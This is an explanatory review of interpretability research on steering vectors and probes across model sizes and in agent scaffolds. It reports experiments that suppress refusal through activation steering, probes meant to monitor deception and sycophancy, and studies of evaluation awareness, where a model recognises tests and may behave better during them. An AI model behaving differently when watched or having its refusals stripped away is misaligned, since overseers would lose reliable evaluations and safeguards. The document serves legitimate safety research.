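An agent works through a task in steps, such as searching for a file, reading the result and deciding what to do next. The software around the model, called a scaffold, sets the format of these steps. In 2026, researchers tested whether steering vectors that suppress refusal have the same effect in a scaffold as in ordinary chat. They used about 200 matched requests per model and compared the effects with those of random vectors of the same length.

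The ratio of the effect in the agent setting to the effect in chat was 2.00 in Gemma 2 9B, 1.41 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.43 in Yi 1.5 9B. In three other models it was not clearly different from 1. Three more had no usable ratio. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused 97.5% of the requests in chat, and any push strong enough to change that rate removed nearly all refusals.

The added direction remained readable in the agents' activations at close to its strength in chat, or above it. The scaffold therefore doesn't erase the vector the researchers added, but this doesn't show that a trait arising without steering looks the same in both settings.

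In Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers added the parts of the scaffold one at a time. The instruction to write each step as a thought, an action and an observation accounted for essentially all the change in steering's effect. The role description, the list of tools and the actual tool results added nothing measurable. Steering only before the first tool result reproduced 88% of the change, while steering only afterward reproduced none of it. Layer 16 was the best of the five layers they tested in both settings.

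### Potency and efficacy

A second set of experiments, covering many steering strengths in six models, shows that such ratios can mislead. In all five cases where the researchers could compute the ratio at several strengths, it crossed 1, so the same vector seemed to work better in agents than in chat at one strength and worse at another.

They separate two properties that pharmacologists also use to describe drugs. Potency concerns how much strength is needed, and efficacy is the largest effect that any strength can reach. A simple curve contains both:

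effect = E_max × c / (c + EC50)

Here c is the steering strength, E_max is the largest possible effect, and EC50 is the strength that produces half of that effect. A lower EC50 means higher potency. Suppose E_max is 90 points and EC50 is 3 in chat, and that one agent setting raises EC50 to 6 while another lowers E_max to 60.

| Strength | Chat | Agent with lower potency | Agent with lower efficacy |
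|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 | 30 | 30 |
| 12 | 72 | 60 | 48 |
| 24 | 80 | 72 | 53 |

At a strength of 3, the two agents look identical. Doubling the strength to 6 restores the original 45 points in the agent with lower potency. The agent with lower efficacy would need a strength of 9 to reach 45 and can never exceed 60.

In the real models, the agent needed stronger steering than chat to reach half the maximum effect (the EC50) in one case and weaker steering in four. Shifting the curve sideways (a change in potency) fit the data better than changing its height (a change in efficacy) in all five cases. Without the highest steering strengths, the shift still fit clearly better in only three. The evidence therefore points toward a change in potency but doesn't rule out a change in efficacy in some models.

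### Lost directions or unsuitable settings?

The failure in R1-Distill could likewise reflect either a low E_max or a high EC50. With an E_max of 90 and an EC50 of 500, a strength of 5 would have an effect of less than 1 point, which is almost the same as the effect with an E_max of zero. We can't distinguish these possibilities using the strengths Liu and Sreedhar tested.

None of this work shows that training a model to reason, or placing it in an agent scaffold, removes a trait direction. Steering an agent seems mainly to require adjusting the vector's strength. The layer and position may matter just as much in reasoning models, because the activations change as the reasoning proceeds. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) already chooses the position more precisely. It makes an agent begin each turn with a heading such as "Search" or "Code" and adds the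 vector only at the marker that opens the heading, just before the model selects an action.

The bias direction in R1-Distill is still the best candidate for one that has really lost its effect. To show this, researchers would need to extract a vector from the model's own reasoning and test it at several layers, increasing the strength until the text breaks down.

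## Are traits easier to read in larger models?

Properties of a text, such as whether a statement is true, are generally easier to read in larger models. The evidence is much weaker for a model's own tendencies, such as sycophancy. Evaluation awareness, the trait with the most data across sizes, first seemed to become more readable with size according to a simple law, but denser sampling of sizes within model families contradicts that law.

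### Truth directions in small and large models

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave simple true and false statements to Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, then plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most. In the 7B model, number comparisons grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". The 13B model separated true from false, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, so a probe trained on one kind would get the other backward. In the 70B model, a single direction separated true from false for both kinds.

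A feature that is only correlated with truth can cause such a reversal. Marks and Tegmark give the example of the close association between "Beijing" and "China", which accompanies truth in "Beijing is in China" but falsehood in "Beijing is not in China". Their probes also transferred better between topics in the larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified Spanish translations as right or wrong with over 95% accuracy.

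In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested more models by training probes on affirmative statements about six topics and testing them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B. They succeeded on four in both Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five in Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six in its Instruct version. Size can't be the only cause of these differences, because the probes did much better on the 8B model than on the older 7B model, and as well as on the 13B one.

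Larger models also have wider residual streams, which give a probe more numbers to work with. But width alone doesn't create a truth direction. When Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random ones, their probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

Differences in knowledge more plausibly explain part of the trend. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which studied small models, found that the more facts a model can't produce, the further a single direction falls short of a full linear probe. A model that doesn't know where a city is can hardly represent whether a statement about the city's location is true. Testing models of every size only on facts they all know would show how much of the trend remains.

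How well a probe works also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B (*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, 2026). From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

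Across its layers, a single model can therefore go through much the same stages that Marks and Tegmark saw as models got larger. Comparing two models at one layer each may confuse a difference in size with a difference in how far the computation has progressed. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B, where Poulis and colleagues found the transition still under way.

### A scaling law for trained probes

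The broadest comparison is *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), which covers 20 base models from five families. Existing safety datasets were too small or too easy to show differences, so the study built six new ones. It trained two kinds of probe on between 32 and a million labeled examples per model and measured the error, defined as 1 − AUROC. The lowest error that probes could reach fell as a power law in model size:

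lowest error = a / N^b

Here N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants that differ between tasks and families. If b were 0.2, for example, a model with ten times as many parameters would have 0.63 times the error, so an AUROC of 0.90 would become 0.937.

The error also fell faster in larger models as labels were added, so a study with few labels may miss some of a large model's advantage. Two narrower studies had similar results. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) probed four sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, for whether the model would recall a fact correctly, and the gain over guessing grew with each increase in size. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) found stronger truth signals in the larger models of each family, but it read them from components inside the layers rather than from the residual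 stream.

This is good evidence that information about texts is easier to read in larger models. But base models don't yet act as assistants, so the safety labels presumably describe the texts rather than the models' own behavior, which is what a monitor for sycophancy or deception has to detect.

### A power law for evaluation awareness?

Evaluation awareness is closer to a behavioral trait, because a model that recognizes a test could behave better during it than in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation awareness becomes easier to read as model size increases, following a power law. It reports testing 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters.

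They built a probe for each layer as a difference in means, using 203 contrasting examples. One example asks whether the model is aware of undergoing an evaluation and offers the answers "Yes" and "No". They then tested the probes on 400 other prompts, taken from a benchmark that labels each prompt as a test or as ordinary use. A prompt's score was its average projection onto the probe direction over all its tokens. For each model they kept the layer with the greatest distance from guessing:

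distance = |AUROC − 0.5|

This distance tended to rise with size, and Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that the trend can forecast evaluation awareness in larger models. But they give no equation or exponent, and their plot shows only a smoothed line. They name ten models in the four families (Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1), so the total of 15 seems to include Qwen 2.5 models that they left out of the trend. Only Gemma 3 contributed more than two sizes.

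They excluded Qwen because its results looked anomalous, which they linked to reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training. Readability did not rise with size in Qwen, so excluding it makes the law look more general than it is. Formatting also affected the results. GPT-OSS-20B's best score was substantially higher with its default chat template than with two alternatives.

A power law in this distance can't continue indefinitely, because the distance can't exceed 0.5. If it were 0.25 at 70 billion parameters and grew with an exponent of 0.2, it would reach 0.5 at about 2.2 trillion parameters. The law for safety probes doesn't have this problem, because an error can keep shrinking toward zero.

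### More sizes within each family

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the test with more sizes per family, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Manek built the probes from the same kind of contrasting examples, tested them on the same benchmark, and also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test. Depth in the table is the position of the best layer for probing, from 0% at the start of the network to 100% at the end.

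| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy of stated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 33% | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 96% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 97% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 56% | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 89% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 98% | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 30% | 50.7% |
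| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 38% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 43% | 51.5% |

Qwen shows no steady trend. Its largest model is 64 times the size of its smallest but scores only 0.019 higher. In Gemma 2, readability falls with each increase in size. A model with 1 billion parameters has the best score of all. These results show that the law isn't universal, but they don't show that the earlier measurements were wrong, because Chaudhary and colleagues tested different generations of Gemma and Llama.

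Memorization of the benchmark probably doesn't explain the exceptions. Manek gave the models the first 60% of some benchmark questions, and no model closely reproduced the rest. The questions were also less predictable than comparable text for every model. The models could still have learned general ideas about AI testing during training.

The probes' AUROCs don't track the accuracy of the models' stated answers either, with a correlation of about −0.09 across the 11 models. Qwen 3B's probe has one of the highest AUROCs, but the model answers slightly worse than chance. Gemma 2B answers correctly 77% of the time, though its probe is no better than Qwen 3B's. The accuracy for Llama 3.2 1B is less certain because only 60% of its answers were usable.

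### How much of the variation is chance?

If a probe carries no information, its AUROC still varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

√((p + n + 1) / (12pn))

where p and n are the numbers of positive and negative examples. The benchmark has 200 of each, which gives √(401 / 480,000), or about 0.029. The score of 0.586 for Gemma 27B is therefore about three standard errors above chance.

But this is the best score from 46 layers. If the layers were independent and none carried a signal, the chance that at least one would score that far from 0.5 in either direction would be about one in eight. Neighboring layers resemble one another, so the real chance is lower, but the evidence for any signal in Gemma 27B is weaker than three standard errors would normally suggest.

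The main exceptions to the power law are harder to attribute to chance. The drop in Gemma from 0.756 to 0.586 is about 4.5 times its standard error, and the drop in Qwen from 0.792 at 3B to 0.690 at 7B is about three times its standard error. The difference between Qwen 14B and 32B could easily be due to chance.

### How the measure can favor large models

Larger models usually have more layers, so picking the best layer gives them more chances at a high score. If the layers were independent and carried no real signal, the best layer's AUROC would typically be 0.064 away from 0.5 in a model with 26 layers and 0.076 away in one with 80. That bias is small, but test prompts and ordinary prompts also differ in length, topic and vocabulary, which can move the AUROC much further than sampling noise. If such differences scattered the layers' AUROCs around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the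 typical best distances would be 0.22 and 0.26, and readability would seem to rise with model size even if no model recognized a test.

Ignoring the sign creates another bias, because AUROCs of 0.2 and 0.8 are the same distance from 0.5. The early-layer truth probes with an AUROC near 0 on negated statements would score close to the maximum distance of 0.5, even though they are almost always wrong. This can favor larger models. In Llama 2, the 13B model separates "larger than" and "smaller than" statements clearly but in opposite directions, while the 7B model mostly groups them by their words. A probe transferred from one kind of statement to the other would get a high distance in the 13B model because its errors are consistent.

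Manek also treats the sign as uninformative and cautions against reading the scores literally, because the probe direction comes from answer tokens while the scores average over whole prompts. The direction points from ordinary use toward tests, but the AUROC counts ordinary prompts as the positive examples. Read literally, a score above 0.5 would mean that ordinary prompts lie further toward the "test" end.

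A fairer comparison would choose the layer and the sign on half of the benchmark and report the AUROC on the other half. It would also include random directions in every model, to show how high the score can get from differences unrelated to evaluation.

### What can a probe read in the first layer?

In both Qwen and Gemma, the best layer is late in the smaller models and earlier in the largest ones, although Qwen 0.5B and Gemma 9B don't fit this pattern neatly. Manek tentatively suggests that larger models represent evaluation more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is available early on.

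The best layer in Qwen 14B is the first of 48, which suggests a simpler explanation. Manek reads the activations before that layer's attention step has moved any information between tokens, so each activation depends only on its own token. The probe direction can then reflect only which answer tokens appeared in the two groups of examples, and averaging over a prompt amounts to scoring it word by word. An AUROC of 0.754 at this point means that the two kinds of prompts use different words, and it isn't evidence that the model recognizes a test.

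The same problem may affect the original trend. Chaudhary and colleagues found that the probe for Gemma 3 27B, one of their largest models, worked best at layer 3, and they called it an outlier.

Even in later layers, a probe may mainly detect a prompt's format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to separate standard benchmark questions from ordinary chat prompts. The probe classified 94.5% of chat prompts as tests after a language model rewrote them in benchmark formats, such as multiple choice. It classified none of the conversational test prompts as tests.

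Training on both formats in both groups reduced the first figure to 7.2% and raised the second to 100%. But the conversational tests all came from one dialogue dataset, so the new probe may have learned to recognize that dataset. Devbunova tested only one model size and used a different probe, so the results don't show whether larger models represent format more clearly. If they do, a scaling trend in evaluation awareness could partly reflect better recognition of multiple-choice questions.

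### Deception, sycophancy and harmful personas

In one comparison within a model family, deception was easier to detect in larger models. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, asked Qwen 2.5 models to argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, then trained probes to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Accuracy was near chance at 1.5 billion parameters, below 70% at 3 billion, and about 80% at 7 and 14 billion. Accuracy reached about 90% in a 7-billion-parameter model distilled for reasoning, so training mattered as well as size.

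Each model wrote its own arguments, which makes the sizes harder to compare. Boxo and colleagues found that only 66.5% of the 1.5B model's responses were deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14B model. If all the failed attempts had stayed in the data with the wrong label, and half of the examples were honest, a perfect detector could have scored at most about 83% on the small model and 90% on the large one. Mislabeling would explain only part of the rise, especially since a filtering step removed some of the failures. But the larger models may also have written honest and deceptive arguments that differ more clearly from each other. Giving every model the same texts would remove this problem, though the probes would then test how models read deception rather than how they produce it.

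Model size has little effect on how easily sycophancy can be read. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) looked for sentences in a model's reasoning that commit it to a user's wrong answer. A sentence counted if stopping just before it and letting the model continue raised the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points. The study included Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, both distilled from DeepSeek R1. The two models have the same number of layers, so neither has more chances at a high score.

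| What the probe does | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Separates sycophantic from correct commitments | 73.8% | 76.1% |
| Separates sycophantic from neutral sentences | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| Predicts preference for the right answer, linear | 28% of variance | 21% of variance |
| Predicts preference for the right answer, nonlinear | 48% of variance | 54% of variance |

The larger model does slightly better on one classification and slightly worse on the other. In the bottom two rows, which cover how strongly the model favors the correct answer over the user's, the nonlinear network does better in the larger model and the linear one does worse. A larger model may therefore hold more information about a trait, but in a form that is harder to read with a single direction. The 8B Llama model in the study scored 84.6% on the first classification, which differs from the Qwen scores by more than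 the two Qwen sizes differ from each other.

Truth probes are also little better at detecting sycophancy in larger models. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked Llama models science and math questions, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who favored a particular answer. They counted an answer as a sycophantic lie if the model had changed it to match the user's. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.59 in the 8B chat model and 0.62 in the 70B one. In the corresponding base models, the AUROC was 0.74 at both sizes. Post-training thus lowered the AUROC by at least 0.12, while the increase in size raised it by at most 0.03.

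A probe trained on both sycophantic lies and the other kinds of falsehood detected all of them well, so the 70B chat model does contain a usable signal. The model's advantage over smaller ones may therefore depend on having labeled examples of the monitored behavior, and the safety-probe study had many.

No published study appears to compare how easily harmful personas can be read in models of different sizes from the same family. Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied one 7B and one 8B model from different developers and left other sizes to future work. The closest evidence is Hollowell's work on emotions in stories, where the main emotion axis in base Gemma 2 models matched human ratings about equally well at all three sizes.

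## Are traits easier to steer in larger models?

Researchers have found no consistent link between a model's size and its steerability. One prominent study concludes that larger models are easier to steer, and another that they are harder. The method for finding steering directions seems to matter more than size. In one 8-billion-parameter model, a better method nearly doubled the success rate.

### The case for larger models

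The main evidence that larger models are easier to steer comes from a paper that Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and two colleagues published in *Science* in February 2026. They concluded that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable," as quoted in UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026). The paper covers 512 concepts of five kinds: fears, moods, places someone might love, experts in academic fields, and personas such as Aristotle. Moods and personas are close to behavioral traits, while the others are mostly topics.

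The same four researchers describe how they find a direction at every layer in an earlier paper, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), *Aggregate and conquer*. For each layer, they train a nonlinear predictor to tell from an activation whether the prompt involves the concept. They then calculate the predictor's gradient at each training example, which is the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise the prediction fastest. They combine the gradients into a matrix:

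M = average of (gradient × gradientᵀ)

The steering direction is the top eigenvector of M, the direction the predictor is most sensitive to overall. The method retrains the predictor with extra weight on the sensitive directions and repeats this a few times.

Using products of gradients keeps opposite gradients from canceling. Suppose the gradient is (2, 1) at one example and (−2, −1) at another. Their average is zero, but M has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), and its top eigenvector points along (2, 1). The eigenvector determines only a line, so the labels are needed to determine which direction along it strengthens the concept.

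This method adds a direction of length 1, multiplied by a chosen strength, at nearly every layer and every token, whereas contrastive activation addition usually changes one layer. According to UC San Diego, finding the directions for a concept takes fewer than 500 training examples and less than a minute on one GPU.

### A better method changes the ranking

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, repeated the test on the same 512 concepts. The steered model answered five questions per concept, such as "What is the scariest thing in the world?", and GPT-4o judged whether each answer fit the concept. The model answered each question at several steering strengths, and only the best result counted. The score is the average success rate.

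The prompts end with a few formatting tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, and the researcher must choose which one to take activations from. The original method always used the token that closes the turn's header. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gave a score of 49.3% overall and only 10.3% for fears. Using the token that opens the header raised the score for fears to 74.5% but lowered the score for moods from 99.0% to 72.5%.

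Davarmanesh and colleagues instead chose, at each layer, the token with the highest attention to the part of the prompt that introduces the concept. This raised the overall score to 78.2%. A plain difference in means scored 74.4% with the same tokens, so the nonlinear predictor accounts for little of the gain.

They then replaced the yes-or-no training labels with graded ones, based on how much attention the token paid to the concept.

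| Training labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 78.2% | 83.0% | 74.7% |
| Graded | 94.8% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Graded, three times the data | Not reported | 84.3% | 85.9% |

With yes-or-no labels, the 8B model scores between the two 70B models. With graded labels, it beats both by at least 11.8 percentage points, and neither 70B model catches up even with three times the data. Giving the yes-or-no version of the 8B model the extra steering strengths used with graded labels left its average unchanged, so those strengths don't explain the gain.

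These results weaken the claim that larger models are easier to steer, because the ranking depends on how the directions were found. They don't show that smaller models are easier to steer, since the new method may suit the 8B model better.

Larger models may also have a narrower range of usable steering strengths, even if some strength works for most questions. The scores don't measure this range. Davarmanesh and colleagues generally chose each model's range so that the weakest setting visibly changed the answer and the strongest made it incomplete or incoherent. With graded labels, the strongest setting was 1.8 times the weakest in the 8B model, but only 1.45 times in Llama 3.1 70B and 1.3 times in Llama 3.3 70B. In Qwen 2.5, the ratio was 1.6 at 14 billion parameters and 1.4 at 32 billion. These ratios are weak evidence because the researchers set the limits roughly, to make the tests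 work.

### Refusal in Llama 2

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, reached the opposite conclusion to the *Science* paper. They applied contrastive activation addition to the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models, using multiple-choice questions about refusing dangerous requests. They added or subtracted a refusal vector at one layer at a time and measured how much the rate of refusal changed. The largest change at any layer shrank with size, and they fitted this curve to it:

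y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

Here x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the largest change. The curve gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model.

The paper calls this curve a scaling law, but its good fit is no evidence for its shape, because a curve with three adjustable numbers can usually be made to pass through three points. About 92% of the fall comes between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the 70-billion-parameter model behaves almost like the 13-billion one. Below about 2.3 billion parameters, the curve gives a change of more than 1, which is impossible for a rate or a probability. The curve levels off at 0.081, so even if it held for larger models, it wouldn't predict that steering will stop working in very large ones.

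The experiment also used a single steering strength. Ali and colleagues scaled each vector to the average length of the activation differences in that model, and this may be a different fraction of the residual stream's length in each model. They leave stronger vectors and steering at several layers to future work, so the larger models might only have needed a stronger vector.

Subtracting the refusal vector had a larger effect than adding it in all three models. Ali and colleagues suspect that RLHF causes this. If a base model is roughly neutral about refusing and RLHF moves refusal close to its maximum, there is more room to reduce refusal than to increase it. They did not test this on base models, and they say it needs experiments on more behaviors.

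The asymmetry doesn't hold for every trait. In Panickssery and colleagues' tests of the 13B model, adding the corrigibility vector had about twice the effect of subtracting it, although there was room to move both ways. Available room therefore can't be the only cause of such differences. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites other work in which models were often easier to steer in one direction than the other and larger models were not necessarily more steerable.

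### False facts in Gemma 3

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 blog post, also reports that larger models were harder to steer in an informal experiment. Claude ran the experiment, an attempt to make Gemma 3 models of several sizes get a simple fact wrong. It subtracted the activation at the word "hawk" from the activation at "owl" in otherwise identical sentences about the caracara, a kind of falcon. It then added the result at various strengths while asking each model what type of bird a caracara is. To check whether steering damaged the models, it also asked each steered model five simple Python coding questions.

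Smaller models had a range of steering strengths at which they called the caracara an owl but could still write code. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Tests of the three smallest models on a geography question and an astronomy question also showed the usable range shrinking with size.

The author chose a false fact because making a model believe one seemed similar to suppressing evaluation awareness, where the goal is to make a model believe that a test is real use. But the author concedes that a well-known fact may be harder to override than a model's vague inference that it is being tested.

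A false fact also differs from a behavioral trait. The owl vector has to overcome an answer the model can recall, while a vector for rudeness mostly changes how the model says things. In a reply to comments, the author suggests that larger models recall facts through circuits that span more layers and contain more redundancy. If so, the results may be better evidence about factual recall than about steering in general.

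Commenters also objected that the method was too simple. One recommended steering more layers and asking more varied questions. Another suggested that larger models have more complicated representations, so adding a vector moves their activations in a straight line into regions they never normally occupy. A third had applied a different technique, which modifies the model's weights, to Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters and saw no clear barrier as size increased.

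Another weakness is that each vector came from a single pair of sentences, so it was probably noisy. The coding test is also coarse, since each question is worth 20 percentage points. In the post, these vectors had a smaller usable range in larger models, but better vectors might not.

### Behaviors differ more consistently than models do

Which behaviors are easy to steer seems fairly consistent from one model to another. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets covering personas, sycophancy, truthfulness and AI risk. They used seven strengths and defined steerability as the slope of a line:

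steerability = change in (score for the answer showing the trait − score for the other answer) per unit of strength

Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.769. The correlation was 0.586 when the prompts included instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior.

Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset rather than the model, because datasets' steerability in Llama correlates with their steerability in Qwen. Size could still have an effect, since a correlation doesn't measure differences in overall level. If every dataset were half as steerable in Qwen as in Llama, the correlation would still be perfect. The two models also come from different families, so even a difference in level would not show an effect of size.

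Part of the consistency, and some of the traits' apparent steerability, may come from the format of the answers. Tan and colleagues balanced the order of the answers when extracting the vectors, but the models were still easier to steer toward one answer position than the other, and often easier to steer toward "Yes" than "No". Which position was easier varied between datasets.

Wu and colleagues provide the best-controlled comparison of model sizes, although they steered toward concepts such as Paris and freedom rather than behavioral traits. They set the steering strength relative to each model's residual stream, and chose the layer and strength using separate concepts from those they tested. The table shows how much steering raised the log-probability of words for the target concept relative to words for a control concept.

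| Family | Effect by size, smallest to largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 9.4; 1.7B: 17.2; 4B: 6.9; 8B: 13.2; 14B: 13.1; 32B: 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B: 11.0; 3B: 13.1; 8B: 11.0; 70B: 4.5 |
| Phi | 3.8B: 29.4; 14B: 17.8 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B: 21.0; 27B: 22.9 |
| Mistral | 8B: 7.0; 24B: 5.5 |

Across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the effect of steering rises by an average of 0.31 with each doubling in size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73), but it falls by 10.3 from the 1.7B model to the 4B model. In Qwen3-8B, steering had a larger average effect for objects (20.4) than for abstract ideas (7.5), which are probably more like behavioral traits.

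Wu and colleagues tested models of 24 billion parameters and above at fewer layers and strengths than smaller models, so the low scores for the largest Qwen3 and Llama models may not reflect a real decline. For instance, they left out the weakest strength, which might have been the best one for some of the large models. They therefore conclude only that steering still works at these sizes.

Other kinds of steering vary just as much between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

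### How the studies compare

| Study | Models | What was steered | Method | Relative strength controlled? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Science* paper by Beaglehole and colleagues | Llama, DeepSeek and others | 512 concepts | Learned direction at nearly every layer | No, tuned for each model | Newer and larger models steer better |
| Davarmanesh and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and 3.3, 8B and 70B | The same 512 concepts | Same, with better tokens and labels | No, tuned for each model | Ranking depends on the method |
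| Ali and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat, 7B, 13B and 70B | Refusal | Difference in means, one layer | No, one strength | Effect shrinks with size |
| *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* | Gemma 3, several sizes | False facts | Difference between two activations | No, many strengths tried | Usable range shrinks with size |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat | 40 behavior datasets | Difference in means, one layer | No, same seven multipliers | Similar behaviors are steerable in both |
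| Wu and colleagues | 17 models, 0.6B to 72B | 24 concepts | Difference in means, one layer | Yes | No clear trend in Qwen3 up to 14B |

The studies also measure different things. The 512-concept test measures whether any steering strength works, Ali and colleagues measure the effect of one strength, and the Gemma test measures the range of strengths that work without too much damage. A large model could do well on the first measure and badly on the other two, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

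The only study that controls for relative steering strength finds no clear trend with model size, but it doesn't test behavioral traits. Wu and colleagues warn that even at the same relative strength, steering can have different effects inside different models.

### Could baselines explain the decline?

If larger chat models refuse dangerous requests more reliably, their high baselines could hide the effect of steering in both directions. Suppose steering changes the log-odds of refusal, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 1 in every model. The refusal rate would then change as follows:

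| Rate before steering | After adding the vector | After subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 80% | 92% | 60% |
| 95% | 98% | 87% |

The push is the same in every row, but the largest change falls from 23 percentage points to 8 as the baseline rises from 50% to 95%. Above 50%, subtracting the vector always has a larger effect than adding it. So a high refusal rate, combined with a small push, could produce both of Ali and colleagues' main findings even if model size didn't affect how strongly the vector acts.

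Whether this happened depends on the baselines of the three Llama 2 models. Reporting the results in log-odds, which have no ceiling, would be a simple test. If the decline in Llama 2 disappeared on that scale, the baselines would be the likely cause. Tan and colleagues' measure, a difference between two scores, also has no ceiling.

### Do later layers drown out the vector?

Ali and colleagues propose that larger models "drown out" a steering vector because they do more computation after it is added. Steering worked best about 40% of the way through each network. The three Llama 2 models have 32, 40 and 80 layers, which leaves about 19, 24 and 48 after that point.

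Their own curve doesn't fit this explanation well. The effect falls by more than half between the 7B and 13B models, which differ by only about 5 later layers. If each additional layer weakened the effect by the same proportion, the 24 further layers in the 70B model would reduce it to about 0.002, but the curve gives 0.08, about 45 times as much. Later layers may still weaken steering, but their number alone can't explain the pattern.

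Redundancy is a slightly different explanation. If several parts of a large model can produce the same behavior, pushing one of them may not be enough to change it. The Gemma post favors this explanation for facts. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes recovers from steering in the middle of an answer, which may be a related effect. If redundancy is the cause, steering many layers should improve results more in large models than in small ones.

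Davarmanesh and colleagues' results provide only a partial test. On a sample of 25 concepts, steering Llama 3.1 8B worked best when they steered all the layers they considered. Steering Llama 3.3 70B worked best with about 70 layers, but worked about as well with roughly half of its layers. These results don't suggest that steering every layer is especially necessary in the larger model. A direct test would compare steering one layer with steering many in both models, using the best strength for each.

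The best layer to steer may also change with model size. Davarmanesh and colleagues used attention to the concept to estimate which layers carry it. The middle layers scored highest in the 8B model, while in the larger models the signal was concentrated in a smaller share of the layers, toward the front in Llama and toward the back in Qwen. Researchers who choose a layer in a small model and steer at the same relative depth in a large one could mistake a poor choice of layer for a loss of steerability.

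### Do larger models have better-formed concepts?

Larger models might be easier to steer because they represent concepts more clearly. This would fit the finding that truth probes work better in larger models, and Billa's prediction that more concepts are steerable in larger Pythia models. The advantage should be greatest for concepts that require knowledge, such as imitating a particular scientist.

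Scores for the five kinds of concept seem to support this at first.

| Kind of concept | 8B, yes-or-no labels | Llama 3.1 70B, yes-or-no labels | 8B, graded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas | 62.7% | 90.1% | 93.6% |
| Places | 77.9% | 88.8% | 95.6% |
| Experts | 78.6% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 91.8% | 96.9% |
| Fears | 72.7% | 56.6% | 91.5% |

With yes-or-no labels, the larger model has its biggest lead on personas and also does better on places and experts. It does worse on moods and fears, which need less specialized knowledge. But graded labels raise the smaller 8B model's score on personas to 93.6%. The 8B model therefore contained enough information about these people to imitate them in short answers, and the method using yes-or-no labels had failed to find good directions for it.

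This doesn't rule out an advantage for larger models on harder concepts. An answer passes the test if it fits the concept, and the questions often ask for no more than 20 words. A model steered toward Gregor Mendel might mention pea plants without being able to discuss genetics as Mendel would.

### Newer models are also trained differently

The more steerable models in the *Science* paper are both newer and larger. Newer models usually have different training data and post-training, so comparing a recent 70B model with an older 8B one can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training.

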